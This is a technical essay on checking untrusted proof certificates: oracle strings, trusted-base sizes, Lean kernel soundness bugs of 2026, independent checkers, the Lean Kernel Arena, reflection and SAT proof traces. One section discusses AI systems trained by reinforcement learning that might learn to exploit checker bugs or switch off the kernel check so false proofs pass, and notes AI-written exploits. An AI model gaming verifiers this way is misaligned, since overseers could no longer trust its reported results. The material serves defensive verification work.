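The number of a choice identifies the same candidate for the supplier and the checker only if both list the candidates in the same order. If a receiver reorders its rules in an update, old oracle strings will mostly stop working, but they won't make the checker accept unsafe code.

Albert, Arenas and colleagues (2010), in *Certificate Size Reduction in Abstraction-Carrying Code*, found a similar dependence in a different kind of certificate, a table of facts about a program, such as the type of result each procedure returns. The supplier's analyzer goes over the program repeatedly until the table stops changing, and the receiver goes over the program once to confirm that the table doesn't change. The supplier can therefore leave out any entry that the receiver will rebuild in that single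 pass.

Suppose a procedure returns either 1.0 or 1, and every integer also counts as a real number. If the analyzer looks at 1.0 first, it records "real", and the 1 does not change this. The receiver can do the same, so the certificate can be empty. If the analyzer looks at 1 first, it records "integer", then has to correct this to "real" and start another pass. The certificate must then contain the entry "real" so that the receiver can avoid the second pass. In tests, leaving out the entries that the receiver could rebuild made certificates 3.35 times smaller with no increase in checking time.

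A supplier can also send a program that generates the proof, and the receiver runs this program in a virtual machine. *Raziel* (2018), a design for private smart contracts, lists this as an option. Sending the program reduces the amount of data sent, but the receiver has to regenerate the whole proof and then check it.

### Where hints stop saving space

The formula log₂ k applies only when the checker can list the candidates. Often it can't, because a step needs a number, a formula or a loop invariant that someone has to invent. For example, a checker may have to confirm that n is composite under the rule that n = a × b for some a and b greater than 1. Only one rule applies, but the checker still needs a value for a. For 8,051, a hint that selects 83 from the numbers between 2 and 90 takes seven bits, as many as 83 written in binary. For the 270-digit number that Weis factored, the hint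 would be one of the factors, which takes 56 bytes, so treating it as a choice among candidates saves no space.

The same difficulty arises with lemmas. The rule "detach" matches every goal B, but it doesn't specify which formula A to use. Later steps sometimes determine A. If they don't, the supplier has to write A out, and the certificate grows by its length. Writing out a new 100-byte formula at each of 10,000 steps takes about 1 MB, while recording a choice among four rules at each step takes 2,500 bytes.

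Java type safety avoids most of this because the loop invariants are essentially lists of the types of the registers in use, which the compiler already knows. Necula and Rahul say their method adapts well when the property is simple or the search for a proof is fairly directed. For policies beyond type safety, Necula expects that a person will generally have to help produce the annotations and proofs, and that the work will grow with the complexity of the policy.

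A short oracle string also doesn't limit the checking time. Suppose the rules are that a is well formed, and that f(x, y) is well formed if x and y are. Every goal then has exactly one matching rule, so the claim that t(30) from the doubling example is well formed needs no hint bits. But a checker that doesn't remember its results will prove 2,147,483,647 goals. If the only rule for P were "to prove P(x), prove P(f(x))", the checker would run forever without reading a bit.

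An attacker could use such a claim to tie up the receiver's machine, so the checker needs a fixed limit on steps and memory. Wu and colleagues set a maximum proof size, and their interpreter stops when a search exceeds it. A limit can make the checker reject a valid certificate but can't make it accept a false claim. The search is deterministic, so if the limit counts steps rather than seconds, the supplier can run the same checker beforehand to find out whether the certificate will pass.

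## How much code and specification must be trusted

To find out how small a trusted base can get, Appel and colleagues built the smallest useful checker they could for real Sparc machine code. They measured size in lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments. They avoided libraries, because they would have had to count that code too, and kept the checker short enough that someone could inspect it in machine language.

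| Part of the trusted base | Lines | Definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Checker, in C | 803 | |
| Logic | 135 | 61 |
| Arithmetic | 160 | 94 |
| How the Sparc encodes instructions | 460 | 334 |
| What each instruction does | 1,005 | 692 |
| Safety rule | 105 | 25 |
| Total | 2,668 | 1,206 |

The safety rule takes only 105 lines. The description of the processor takes 1,465, which is more than half of the total and nearly twice the length of the checker. Each instruction needs a definition like the following one for addition, where r and m are the registers and memory before the instruction, and r' and m' are the registers and memory after it:

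```
add(i, j, k):   r'(i) = r(j) + r(k)
                r'(x) = r(x)    for every other register x
                m' = m
```

Some mistakes in such definitions don't compromise safety. If the author forgets the second line, the model allows an addition to change any other register. Some safe programs then can't be certified, but no unsafe program can be. Leaving out a whole instruction is also safe, because the safety rule treats any missing instruction as illegal. Appel and colleagues, for example, specified only part of the Sparc's instruction set. But if the author writes `m' = m` for an instruction that stores a value in memory, the checker will accept proofs that rely on values the program has already overwritten.

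A large proof also contains hundreds of the supplier's own definitions. The checker verifies each one before using it, so the only definitions the receiver has to trust are those that the safety claim refers to, directly or through other definitions.

### Larger trusted bases

Wu and colleagues estimate the trusted base of Necula's oracle-based system at about 26,000 lines. The program that computes the verification condition makes up 23,000 of them, the proof checker 1,400, and the typing rules 700. The rest is the small search engine. Appel's system needs no verification condition because its proofs are directly about the machine code.

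Java virtual machines, which also run foreign code after checking it, have trusted bases of 50,000 to 200,000 lines. Appel and colleagues give 36,000 lines for SpecialJ, Necula's Java system, probably because they count the runtime software that Java programs need.

They also cite an average of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in the first web browsers that could run Java. At that rate, Appel's system would have about one bug, Necula's 26,000 lines about nine, and a Java virtual machine 17 to 67. These estimates are rough at best, because a line of logic is not much like a line of browser code.

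### What makes a proof assistant's kernel large

In *The State of Lean*, a January 2026 talk, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), put its kernel at about 8,000 lines of C++, ten times the size of Appel's checker. He did not say whether this includes comments. The kernel of HOL Light and the simplest Metamath verifiers take a few hundred lines, Isabelle's kernel takes a few thousand, and Rocq's takes more than ten thousand. These figures were not all counted the same way, so only the large differences are meaningful.

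A basic Metamath verifier does little more than substitute expressions for variables and compare the results. Lean's kernel has to support a much richer language, and inductive types account for much of the difficulty. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. For example, a natural number is either 0 or the successor of a natural number. The kernel uses this list to generate a recursor, the rule for proofs by induction and recursive definitions on that type.

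The kernel also has to reject definitions that would make the logic inconsistent. For example, a definition might say that the only way to build a value of type D is from a function that turns any D into a contradiction. Applying the function inside a D to that same D would then give a contradiction. This argument is itself a function from D to a contradiction, so it can be used to build a D, and that D gives a contradiction with no further assumptions. The kernel therefore has to check whether D appears among the inputs of the functions used to build it, even where D is hidden inside another type or appears only after a computation.

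Making a proof checker faster adds more code that must be trusted. Lean's kernel stores the results of earlier comparisons and uses GMP, a C library, for arithmetic on large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 have bugs that can make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases used GMP 6.1.2 until August 2026, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

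### Kernel bugs found in 2026

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Usually, one accepted proof of False, the statement that is never true, can be used to prove any other statement. The notes for Lean releases between July 22 and August 21, 2026, list fixes for eight soundness bugs in the kernel and surrounding code.

The best-known case concerns the Collatz conjecture, which is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise triple it and add one. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes Lean's developers as saying that they pushed a fix one hour after his report.

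The bug was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that the kernel skipped a type check when such a type had an unused parameter.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more bugs, which he had found with the company's internal models:

- **Remembered comparisons.** The kernel's test for whether two expressions are equal sometimes misses an equality. It could recognize that A equals B and that B equals C, but fail to recognize that A equals C. The kernel also grouped expressions it had found equal, so its answer about A and C depended on which questions it had asked before. A proof could exploit the changing answers to obtain a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed.
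- **A "no" that meant "unclear".** When the kernel couldn't determine whether a term was a proposition, it treated the answer as no and skipped a safety check. It should have rejected the term.
- **A counter that overflowed.** Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs need, counts the references to each object in memory with a 32-bit number. On a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory, an attacker could make the counter wrap around to zero, corrupt the kernel's memory and obtain a proof of False.

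The bug in remembered comparisons had been in Lean for several releases. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* lists versions 4.28.0, 4.29.1 and 4.33.0 among those affected. All three bugs need deliberately constructed input, so the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes them as a concern for proofs from untrusted sources, not for people who compile their own work. That concern applies to safety certificates, which by definition come from untrusted suppliers.

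The developers also added safeguards to limit the damage from similar bugs. The kernel now checks the recursors it generates and rejects numbers larger than 128 MB. Without that limit, a short proof could make the kernel compute a number many gigabytes in size.

Other proof assistants have had soundness bugs too. *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's creator Lawrence Paulson, mentions some in Isabelle and acknowledges that "a new and monstrous bug" could turn up tomorrow. In 2019 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, who work on Rocq, reported that about one critical bug a year had been found in its kernel. Lean's eight in a month are therefore unusual, but the number found depends on how hard people look, and at least five of Lean's were found with the help of AI.

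### Using several checkers

Lean can export a proof as data, and a receiver can check it with several independently written kernels. De Moura argues that if they all accept the proof, a bug is very unlikely to affect every one of them.

Using two checkers works well against accidents. If each has a one in 1,000 chance of accepting a given faulty proof and their errors are independent, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. But an attacker can write one proof that exploits a bug in the first checker and an unrelated bug in the second. Kumar did this with the Collatz "disproof". Nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, did not have the official kernel's bug, but it had a different one. Someone had independently reported that bug, and Nanoda's developer fixed it at about the same time.

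Independent checkers can share the same mistake. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited a "no" returned when the answer was unclear. But it rejected both known exploits of the bug in remembered comparisons, and the overflowing counter didn't affect it because it doesn't use Lean's runtime. Using Nanoda as a second checker would therefore have stopped two of the three attacks.

One likely reason for shared mistakes is that developers of new checkers have little to go by except the official kernel. Joachim Breitner says in the discussion *Lean Kernel Arena* (2026) that the specification for external checkers is unclear. Some checkers also share code. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a modified copy of nanoda, which would probably inherit most of nanoda's bugs.

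Running more checkers takes more machine time, and each checker's developers have to keep up with changes to Lean. Wrong rejections also become more common if a receiver requires every checker to accept, because one incomplete checker is enough to block a valid certificate.

### Testing checkers with false proofs

Breitner's Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on proofs that they should accept and proofs that they should reject. The round in progress in November 2026 had 150 valid proofs, 97 invalid ones and 30 corner cases in which either answer is acceptable. It tested 36 checkers, counting variants of the same program separately. Eleven, including the official kernel, gave the right answer on all 247 proofs with an expected outcome. Nine each accepted between one and six invalid proofs.

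Many of these checkers are experiments, including ones written in COBOL, TeX and Fortran, and de Moura hopes that writing a Lean kernel will become a standard university exercise. Still, a checker can handle valid proofs almost perfectly and be unsafe. The Fortran checker accepted 148 of the 150 valid proofs and declined the other two, but it also accepted six of the invalid proofs, a flaw that testing only on real mathematics would not have revealed.

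Breitner reported in February 2026 that writing the tests had already uncovered problems in two external checkers. Kernel bugs found later, such as the one in remembered comparisons, have become permanent tests. A perfect score therefore means a checker resists the known attacks in the collection. The official kernel passes today, but the version from early August would fail some of the tests added since.

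### Checkers that are proved correct

One can also prove that a checker accepts only valid proofs. Candle, a version of HOL Light, has such a proof, which extends down to the machine code that runs. MetaRocq includes a checker for most of Rocq's logic, written and verified in Rocq itself.

A proof of this kind reduces the code that people have to read, but they still have to trust its assumptions. Gödel showed that a consistent system that includes arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so MetaRocq assumes, without proving it in Rocq, that computation in Rocq's logic always terminates. The receiver also has to trust the proof assistant that checked the correctness proof and the specification of a valid proof.

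Verification takes a lot of expert work, and the verified version may support fewer features or run more slowly. Lean4Lean is a kernel for Lean written in Lean, so theorems about it can be proved in Lean itself. In the Arena, it accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs but rejected seven of the 150 valid ones. Lean's developers believe it never had the bug in which "no" meant "unclear". But it runs on Lean's runtime, so a correctness proof for its source code would not have ruled out problems like the overflowing counter. A proof that reaches the machine code, like Candle's, covers more of the software that could fail.

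### Checking that the theorem is the right one

In Appel's system, the supplier sends only a proof. A Lean submission is usually a source file, which can add axioms, redefine notation and run programs while Lean compiles it. The file can therefore appear to prove the expected theorem while proving something else or nothing at all. SafeVerify and comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, guard against this by comparing the submission with a trusted file, called the challenge, that states the theorem without a proof. In the discussion *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), comparator's developer Henrik Böving describes roughly these steps:

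1. The receiver lists the theorems to check and the axioms that the proof may use.
2. Comparator compiles the challenge.
3. It compiles the submission in a sandbox, so that programs inside the submission can't interfere with the rest of the machine.
4. A separate process, also in a sandbox, exports the compiled submission as data.
5. Comparator confirms that the submission uses only permitted axioms, and that the theorems' statements and all the definitions behind them are identical in both files.
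6. The kernel checks the proofs.

The code for the last two steps was 176 lines in October 2025, not counting the kernel. The receiver also has to trust the sandbox and the code that exports and reads the data. Three of the eight bugs from July and August did not affect users of comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) reports that one of these three required a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. But comparator relies on a kernel for its last step, so it can't stop attacks that work through exported proofs. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) marks two bugs of this kind, including the one behind the Collatz "disproof", and recommends external checkers such as nanoda as a further defense.

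SafeVerify also compares statements, checks axioms and reruns the proofs through the kernel. In 2025 it could handle only single files and didn't allow custom axioms. In January 2026 Jason Rute noted that James Hanson had recently found tricks that worked against SafeVerify but not against comparator.

These tools assume that the challenge is correct. Rute suggested generating challenges automatically from long AI-written proofs, so people would have to read only the statement and its definitions. Böving warned that this is an easy mistake to make, because an untrusted source would then influence the one file that comparator trusts completely. Rute also expects many challenges to contain mistakes.

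Austin Hatfield, for example, tested AI on 297 supposedly unsolved conjectures. His software accepted one proof, which Gemini 3 Flash had found in 178 seconds. In the discussion *zero-trust AI benchmark* (Hatfield, 2026), Paul Lezeau pointed out that the statement was a trivial bound already in the literature, which someone had mislabeled as an open problem. Hatfield hadn't used comparator, but it would not have helped, because the AI had proved the statement it was given.

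### Proofs from AI systems trained to pass a checker

A mathematician who makes an honest mistake is unlikely to hit an obscure kernel bug by chance. But an AI system trained by reinforcement learning is rewarded whenever the checker accepts its proof, so if it stumbles on a trick that makes false proofs pass, training will make the trick more frequent. Rute gives the example of a model that switches off the kernel check after its proof fails only that check. This might happen rarely enough that nobody would notice.

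Developers therefore need strict checking during training as well as for the final result, but it is slow. In Böving's test, comparator took 20 seconds on one processor core to check a proof about an Erdős problem, because it rechecked all of Mathlib. He guessed that training would require each check to take about one second or less. Jannis Limperg explained that expensive graphics processors sit idle while the checker runs.

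A faster version could treat theorems from a trusted copy of Mathlib as axioms and skip checking their proofs. Böving didn't want this in the official tool, because people would no longer know exactly what a pass meant. Niels Voss asked that any fast version at least have a different name. A developer could use the fast version to train a model and the strict one for results that matter, but the model might then learn tricks that only the strict version catches.

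In February 2026 Adomas Baliuka knew of no language model that had used such tricks to cheat on a benchmark, but expected that some might in time. The bugs from that summer show that AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in a kernel. After Selsam reported the bug in remembered comparisons, an OpenAI agent wrote two exploits for it. This doesn't show that AI systems tend to cheat when asked for an honest proof. But because they are able to, a receiver who can't tell how a supplier trained its model has good reason to treat every submission as a possible attack.

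### Errors outside the kernel

In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, showed a nonsensical short proof that Lean marked as correct. The company had found the underlying bug while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The bug was in a low-level function for splitting text, not in the kernel's logic. The function's compiled version did not match its definition in the logic.

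A specification can stay wrong for more than a year. Symbolic Software (2026) reported an error in the formal specification of ML-KEM, an encryption standard designed to resist quantum computers, in the verified cryptography library libcrux. It says the error had been there since the first version of the specification in August 2024. A proof that the code matches the specification should have exposed the error, but the developers had put that module on a list of modules whose proofs the build accepts without checking, while a status page listed it as verified. This account is one side of a dispute with the library's developers.

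A program can also fail in places that its specification doesn't cover. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* describes tests of a program for ZIP archives that its author had proved correct in Lean. A 156-byte file triggered a memory error in Lean's runtime, and the bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026. The tests also crashed the program through the code that reads the archive's structure, which had no proof. However, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), 105 million test runs found no memory errors in the application's code outside the runtime.

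## Replacing proof steps with computation

Appel and colleagues shortened arithmetic proofs by building 32-bit operations into their checker. Rocq and Lean have kernels that can, more generally, run programs written in the logic itself. This allows a technique called reflection, in which a supplier writes a program that decides some kind of claim, proves once that its "yes" answers are correct, and lets the kernel run it whenever such a claim comes up. The certificate no longer lists the individual steps, because the kernel carries them out as a computation.

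### A primality proof in one line

In these logics, two statements count as the same if computation turns one into the other. The rule `refl`, by which everything equals itself, proves 4 = 4. *A Lazy, Concurrent Convertibility Checker* (Courant and Leroy, 2025) explains that `refl` also proves 2 + 2 = 4 without any deduction, because 2 + 2 computes to 4.

The Lucas-Lehmer test, which decides whether a number of the form 2ᵖ − 1 is prime, shows what this can save:

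```
test(p):  s = 4
          repeat p - 2 times:  s = (s*s - 2) mod (2^p - 1)
          return true if p > 2 and s = 0, otherwise false

sound:    for every p, if test(p) = true, then 2^p - 1 is prime
```

For p = 7 the number is 127, and s takes the values 4, 14, 67, 42, 111 and 0. A step-by-step proof has to establish each of these values. To get from 14 to 67, for example, it shows that 14 × 14 = 196, that 196 − 2 = 194, and that 194 leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 127. That makes 15 equations for the five rounds. With reflection, the whole proof is `sound 7 refl`, and the kernel checks it as follows:

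1. It puts 7 in place of p in the theorem `sound`, which now requires a proof that test(7) = true.
2. It finds `refl`, which proves that true = true.
3. It runs test(7) and gets true, so the two statements are the same.
4. It accepts that 2⁷ − 1 is prime.

For p = 11, the last value of s is 1,736, so the test returns false and the kernel rejects `sound 11 refl`. (The number is 2,047, or 23 × 89.)

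The saving grows with p. For p = 127, the number 2^127 − 1 has 39 digits and the test takes 125 rounds. If a proof has to multiply bit by bit, each squaring of a 127-bit number takes about 16,000 small steps, so the squarings alone take about two million. The reflective proof is `sound 127 refl`, which is two characters longer than `sound 7 refl`, the proof for 2^7 − 1 = 127. The supplier also has to send the program and the proof of `sound`, but only once for all values of p.

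Only a program's "yes" answers need a soundness proof. If the program wrongly answers "no", the supplier has to prove the claim some other way, but the error doesn't produce a false theorem.

### Three ways to run the program

Checking now takes as long as the program runs, so the speed of the kernel's evaluator matters. Rocq can run the program in three ways. Ordinary reduction rewrites the term piece by piece. The command `vm_compute` translates the term into bytecode, the instructions of a simple virtual machine. The command `native_compute` translates it into OCaml, the language in which Rocq itself is written, and compiles the result to machine code. Boespflug, Dénès and Grégoire (2011), in *Full reduction at full throttle*, compared the three on a 64-bit machine with 4 GB of memory:

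| Program | Ordinary reduction | Bytecode | Native code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas-Lehmer test | 10 min 10 s | 29.8 s | 8.47 s |
| Checking a pigeonhole formula | 4 min 53 s | 21.98 s | 11.36 s |
| Solving any 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube in at most 11 moves | out of memory | 15.62 s | 4.48 s |
| 2²⁷ trivial function calls | 2 min 27 s | 14.32 s | 1.05 s |
| Main computation of the four-color proof | not tested | 3 h 7 min | 34 min 47 s |

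Where all three methods finished, bytecode was 10 to 20 times faster than ordinary reduction. Native code was 2 to 14 times faster than bytecode.

Ordinary reduction adds nothing to the trusted base, because the kernel already needs it to compare terms. Bytecode adds a small compiler and the virtual machine, and native code adds the entire OCaml compiler. Boespflug and colleagues point out that Rocq's users already rely on this compiler, since it compiled Rocq. That is less reassuring when certificates come from strangers, because an attacker could write a program to trigger a compiler bug that has no effect on Rocq's own source code.

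### Native evaluation in Lean

Users of `native_decide`, Lean's command for native evaluation, have to trust the compiler and any replacement code that programmers have attached to functions for speed. Compiled programs run the replacement, while the logic uses the original definition, and Lean does not require the two to agree. If they differ on even one input, native evaluation can yield "true" where the definition yields "false", and the two results together prove False. The text-splitting function that Trail of Bits exploited had this kind of mismatch.

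Any library can add replacements, and each one becomes part of the trusted base. Mario Carneiro therefore described the command as trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler" in the discussion *ofReduceBool and all that* (2025). The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* treats native evaluation as less of a concern inside well-tested commands, where the extra trusted code is fixed and Lean's developers have vetted it, but warns that using it directly can produce invalid proofs.

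Lean used to record native evaluation as one general axiom, which didn't show which computed results a theorem relied on. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced in February 2026 that Lean would instead add each computation's result as a separate axiom. A reader can now list these axioms and jump to the command that added each one. A receiver who permits only Lean's three standard axioms will reject every proof that uses native evaluation. In Rocq, `native_compute` adds no axiom, so a theorem's list of axioms doesn't show that it depends on the compiler.

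### The four-color theorem

Four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ. The usual proof assumes that some map needs five and looks at the smallest such map. It has two parts:

- **Unavoidability.** The smallest map must contain at least one of 633 particular groups of regions, called configurations.
- **Reducibility.** None of these configurations can occur in a smallest map.

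Together the two parts give a contradiction. Reducibility takes most of the computing time.

Gonthier's *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* uses reflection to prove that configurations are reducible. Gonthier wrote a program, `check_reducible`, and proved that a configuration is reducible whenever the program returns true for it. The proof for one configuration then has two logical steps: applying this lemma and noting that true = true. One of the larger configurations can be described by a string of 43 letters and numbers, but a proof written out in full would have to go through 20 million cases. Coq (now Rocq) took an hour to check the two-step proof.

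The whole proof took three days to check. Gonthier does not give the proof term's size but calls it reasonable, because the term records the logical steps and not the computation. The proof script has about 60,000 lines. A reader has to trust about 230 of them, which define maps, coloring and the real numbers.

The C programs of Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas, who compiled the list of 633 configurations, had taken only three hours on computers ten years older. Coq's language had no arrays and no way to modify data in place, so Gonthier couldn't copy their programming tricks. He recovered some of the lost speed with more sophisticated algorithms. Robertson and colleagues had kept their programs simple so that people could review them, but Gonthier didn't need to keep his simple, because his soundness proof covered the algorithms.

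### Sorting nine numbers with 25 comparisons

The four-color program runs its own search. When a search requires too much computation for a verified program, an untrusted program can run it and record the results.

A sorting network sorts with a fixed list of comparators, each of which compares the values at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A network from 1964 sorts nine values with 25 comparators. *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues, 2014) showed by computer that 24 are not enough.

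Their program starts with an empty network and repeatedly adds one comparator in every possible way. After each round, it discards any network that another makes redundant. Network A makes B redundant if, after some renumbering of the positions, every output A can produce is also a possible output of B. If B can be extended to a sorting network of some size, so can A. The program only needs to consider inputs made of zeros and ones, so each network has at most 512 outputs to compare. Finding a suitable renumbering is harder, because each pair of networks has 362,880 candidates and the largest round has about 18 million networks. The search took about three weeks on 288 threads and used more than ten years of processor time.

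For each discarded network, the program logged the two networks and the renumbering. The log has nearly 70 million entries and takes up 27 GB, or a little under 400 bytes per entry. Each entry is a complete witness that the checker can confirm directly, unlike the bits of an oracle string.

Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015), in *Optimizing a Certified Proof Checker for a Large-Scale Computer-Generated Proof*, describe a checker that reads this log. The checker generates the networks itself and discards a network only after confirming its log entry. It ignores invalid entries, so its soundness theorem holds for any log, including a malicious one. But they estimated that their first version would take 20 years to check the nine-input proof.

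They sped up the checker largely by preparing the log better. They listed the discarded networks in the order the checker generates them, so that it could remove them all in a single pass. They also shortened chains of redundancy. If A makes B redundant and B makes C redundant, the new log states that A makes C redundant. The checker then only has to confirm that A is among the remaining networks, which are about 5% of the total in the rounds that need the most computation. For eight inputs, these changes cut the running time from 1,985 minutes to 167.

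Storing data in search trees instead of lists later cut the time from 126 minutes to 48. Replacing numbers built from 0 and successor with ordinary machine integers saved the most memory, reducing usage from 2,536 MB to 844 MB.

The final version checked the nine-input proof in 163.8 hours with 50.05 GB of memory. Each change, including the new correctness proofs, took about a day, whereas the original theory took three months. Cruz-Filipe, Larsen and Schneider-Kamp recommend this approach in general in *How to Get More Out of Your Oracles*, because nobody has to prove the supplier's code correct. For example, if a checker needs a sorted list of prime factors, the supplier can sort it and the checker only has to confirm the order.

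This last computation took place outside Coq's kernel. Coq translated the verified checker into a Haskell program, which printed "yes 9 25" rather than producing a Coq theorem. A user therefore also has to trust the translation, the Haskell compiler and the five operations on machine integers that replaced verified ones. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp consider these operations a small risk, since they only handle numbers up to 25 and every case can be tested.

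### Checking a solver's work inside Lean

Lean's command `bv_decide` also has an untrusted program do the search, but it produces a theorem. It proves claims about machine words of fixed length. An example is that x + y equals (x AND y) + (x OR y) for all 64-bit words, where AND and OR work bit by bit. It proceeds as follows:

1. It translates the opposite of the claim into a formula over individual bits.
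2. An external SAT solver finds that no values make the formula true, and writes a solver trace.
3. A checker, which Lean's developers wrote and proved correct in Lean, runs on the formula and the trace as compiled code.
4. If the checker returns true, its soundness theorem implies that the formula has no solution, so the claim holds.

The alternative is to turn each line of the trace into a proof step for the kernel, as Mathlib's command `lrat_proof` does. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, tried both methods on a 63 MB trace for the claim that ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes. The step-by-step method ran out of memory. Szeider's tool, which uses the same verified checker as `bv_decide`, produced the theorem in 15.8 seconds with 1.52 GB of memory. *PBLean* (2026), which imports proofs about inequalities between sums of true/false variables, similarly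 reports that its explicit proof terms work only for small problems, while its reflective checker handles proofs with thousands of steps.

Large results can depend on many native evaluations. Szeider's tool also proved that any group of 18 people includes four who all know each other or four who are all strangers, and that 17 people are not always enough. The proof splits into 1,024 cases, and the theorem depends on 1,027 native-evaluation axioms.

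Such axioms can contradict each other even if every check runs correctly. Szeider's tool can read a trace while the solver is still writing it. An earlier version used the same constant for the incoming data in every evaluation. A logical constant has only one value, but this one stood for a different trace each time, so the resulting axioms could not all be true. Szeider had used this version to check 174 TB of traces for a geometry problem, and every trace had passed. He does not claim to have proved the theorem, because repairing the proof would require solving the whole problem again.

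### Short terms with long computations

A reflective certificate can be very short and still take a very long time to check. The term `sound 1000000007 refl` is only seven characters longer than `sound 127 refl`, but if a supplier sends it, the kernel has to run about a billion rounds of the Lucas-Lehmer test on numbers with a billion bits.

In that case the receiver can at least see the large number. Courant and Leroy give an example where the time depends on how the kernel compares two terms:

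```
f0(x) = x
f1(x) = f0(f0(x))
f2(x) = f1(f1(x))
f3(x) = f2(f2(x))
f4(x) = f3(f3(x))

claim:  f4(f4(... f4(0) ...)) = f4(f4(... f4(0) ...))
```

Each side has 30 nested uses of f4. Both sides start with f4, so a kernel can compare their arguments, which also start with f4, and continue down to 0. This takes 30 comparisons, and the number grows linearly with the depth of nesting. If the kernel instead replaces the functions with their definitions, each side expands to 480 uses of f0. A kernel that expands one side at a time can then reach a huge number of combinations of partly expanded left and right sides, which grows exponentially with the depth.

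Rocq compares the arguments first and takes 20 microseconds. One version of Courant and Leroy's checker took 60 microseconds when it expanded older definitions first and 0.18 seconds, 3,000 times as long, when it expanded newer ones first. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/identical-nesting"* contains the same claim in an 8.7 KB file. The checkers that accepted it took between 0.46 milliseconds and 21 seconds.

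Comparing arguments first can be slower. Let `zero` be a function that ignores its input and returns 0, and suppose we want to check that zero(2¹⁵) = zero(2¹⁶), with neither power computed yet. Rocq first tries to show that the two powers are equal, which takes 0.14 seconds and fails. Expanding `zero` on both sides gives 0 = 0, and Courant and Leroy's checker finished in 5 microseconds.

Their algorithm tries the possible orders in parallel and stops when one of them gives an answer. Its running time is at most exponential in the size of the shortest derivation that settles the question. Checkers that follow one order at a time have no such guarantee, since they can get stuck on a long computation when a short one would settle the question. But even the new algorithm has no useful time limit based on the size of the terms alone. A 1979 result by Statman, which Courant and Leroy cite, implies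 that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time needed to compare two terms of a given size, even in a much simpler logic than Rocq's.

### Limits on time and memory

Limiting the size of certificates therefore doesn't ensure that a receiver can check them quickly. As with oracle strings, the receiver also has to limit the amount of computation.

Reflection makes it harder for a supplier to predict whether a certificate will stay within the limit. A kernel can count its own reduction steps, but compiled code bypasses that counter. The operating system then has to enforce limits on time and memory, and the time depends on the machine. Running times also vary widely between checkers. The Arena allows 40 seconds for the nesting test, and two of the checkers that accepted the claim would have failed with a limit of one second.

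Memory limits can have the same effect. Szeider gave his tool 4.3 GB to check a 58.7 GB trace, and the system stopped it after 33 minutes. When the tool regularly cleared records of deleted formulas, it finished checking the same trace with 2.18 GB. A receiver should therefore publish the exact checker, its settings and the evaluation method along with the limit, so that suppliers can test their certificates under the same conditions. The receiver can also restrict certificates to a format simple enough that someone can prove time and memory bounds for the checker.

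## Proofs recorded by automated solvers

The solver traces that Szeider's tool checks use a very simple format. Each line adds or deletes clauses, and a checker confirms an added clause by looking at a few earlier ones. The traces can still be enormous, because solvers often work through cases and the trace has to cover each one.

### What a SAT solver records

A SAT solver takes a formula made of clauses. Each clause is a list of true/false variables, some of them negated, joined by "or", and a solution must make every clause true. If the solver finds a solution, it serves as the certificate. If there is none, the solver can only provide a trace of its work. When the values it tries lead to a contradiction, the solver learns a new clause that rules out the combination responsible. The trace lists these learned clauses in order and ends with the empty clause, which has no variables and so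 cannot be true.

Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives a formula that is small enough to follow by hand:

```
1:  x or y
2:  x or not y
3:  not x or y
4:  not x or not y
```

Each clause rules out one of the four combinations of x and y, so there is no solution. In DRAT, a standard trace format introduced in 2014, the proof has two lines. The number 1 stands for x, and a 0 ends each clause:

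```
1 0
0
```

The checker handles them as follows:

1. The first line adds the clause "x". The checker assumes that x is false and searches for a clause with only one option left. Clause 1 forces y to be true. Clause 2 is then false, so x must be true.
2. The second line adds the empty clause. The checker now knows that x is true and searches again. Clause 3 forces y to be true, and clause 4 is then false. This time the checker assumed nothing, so the formula has no solution.

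The LRAT format gives each new clause a number and adds a list of hints:

```
5 1 0 1 2 0
6 0 5 3 4 0
```

The first line adds clause 5, which is "x", with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. The second adds clause 6, the empty clause, with clauses 5, 3 and 4 as hints. The checker reasons as before, but it reads the hinted clauses in order instead of searching. It rejects a line with a wrong hint. If the first line had hints 1 and 3, for example, the checker would find no contradiction, because clause 3 is already true when x is false.

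A DRAT checker has to search for each forced value. This takes almost no time with four clauses, but with millions the checker needs the same elaborate data structures that solvers use, and many of the values it finds are irrelevant to the contradiction. An LRAT checker needs little more than a table of clauses. Philipp's formal theory of LRAT, which includes a checker and its soundness proof, has 1,408 lines, compared with 14,624 for the corresponding theory for SMT proofs.

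Deletion lines keep the clause table small. In a 491 GB trace that Szeider checked, at most 0.20% of the added clauses were in use at once.

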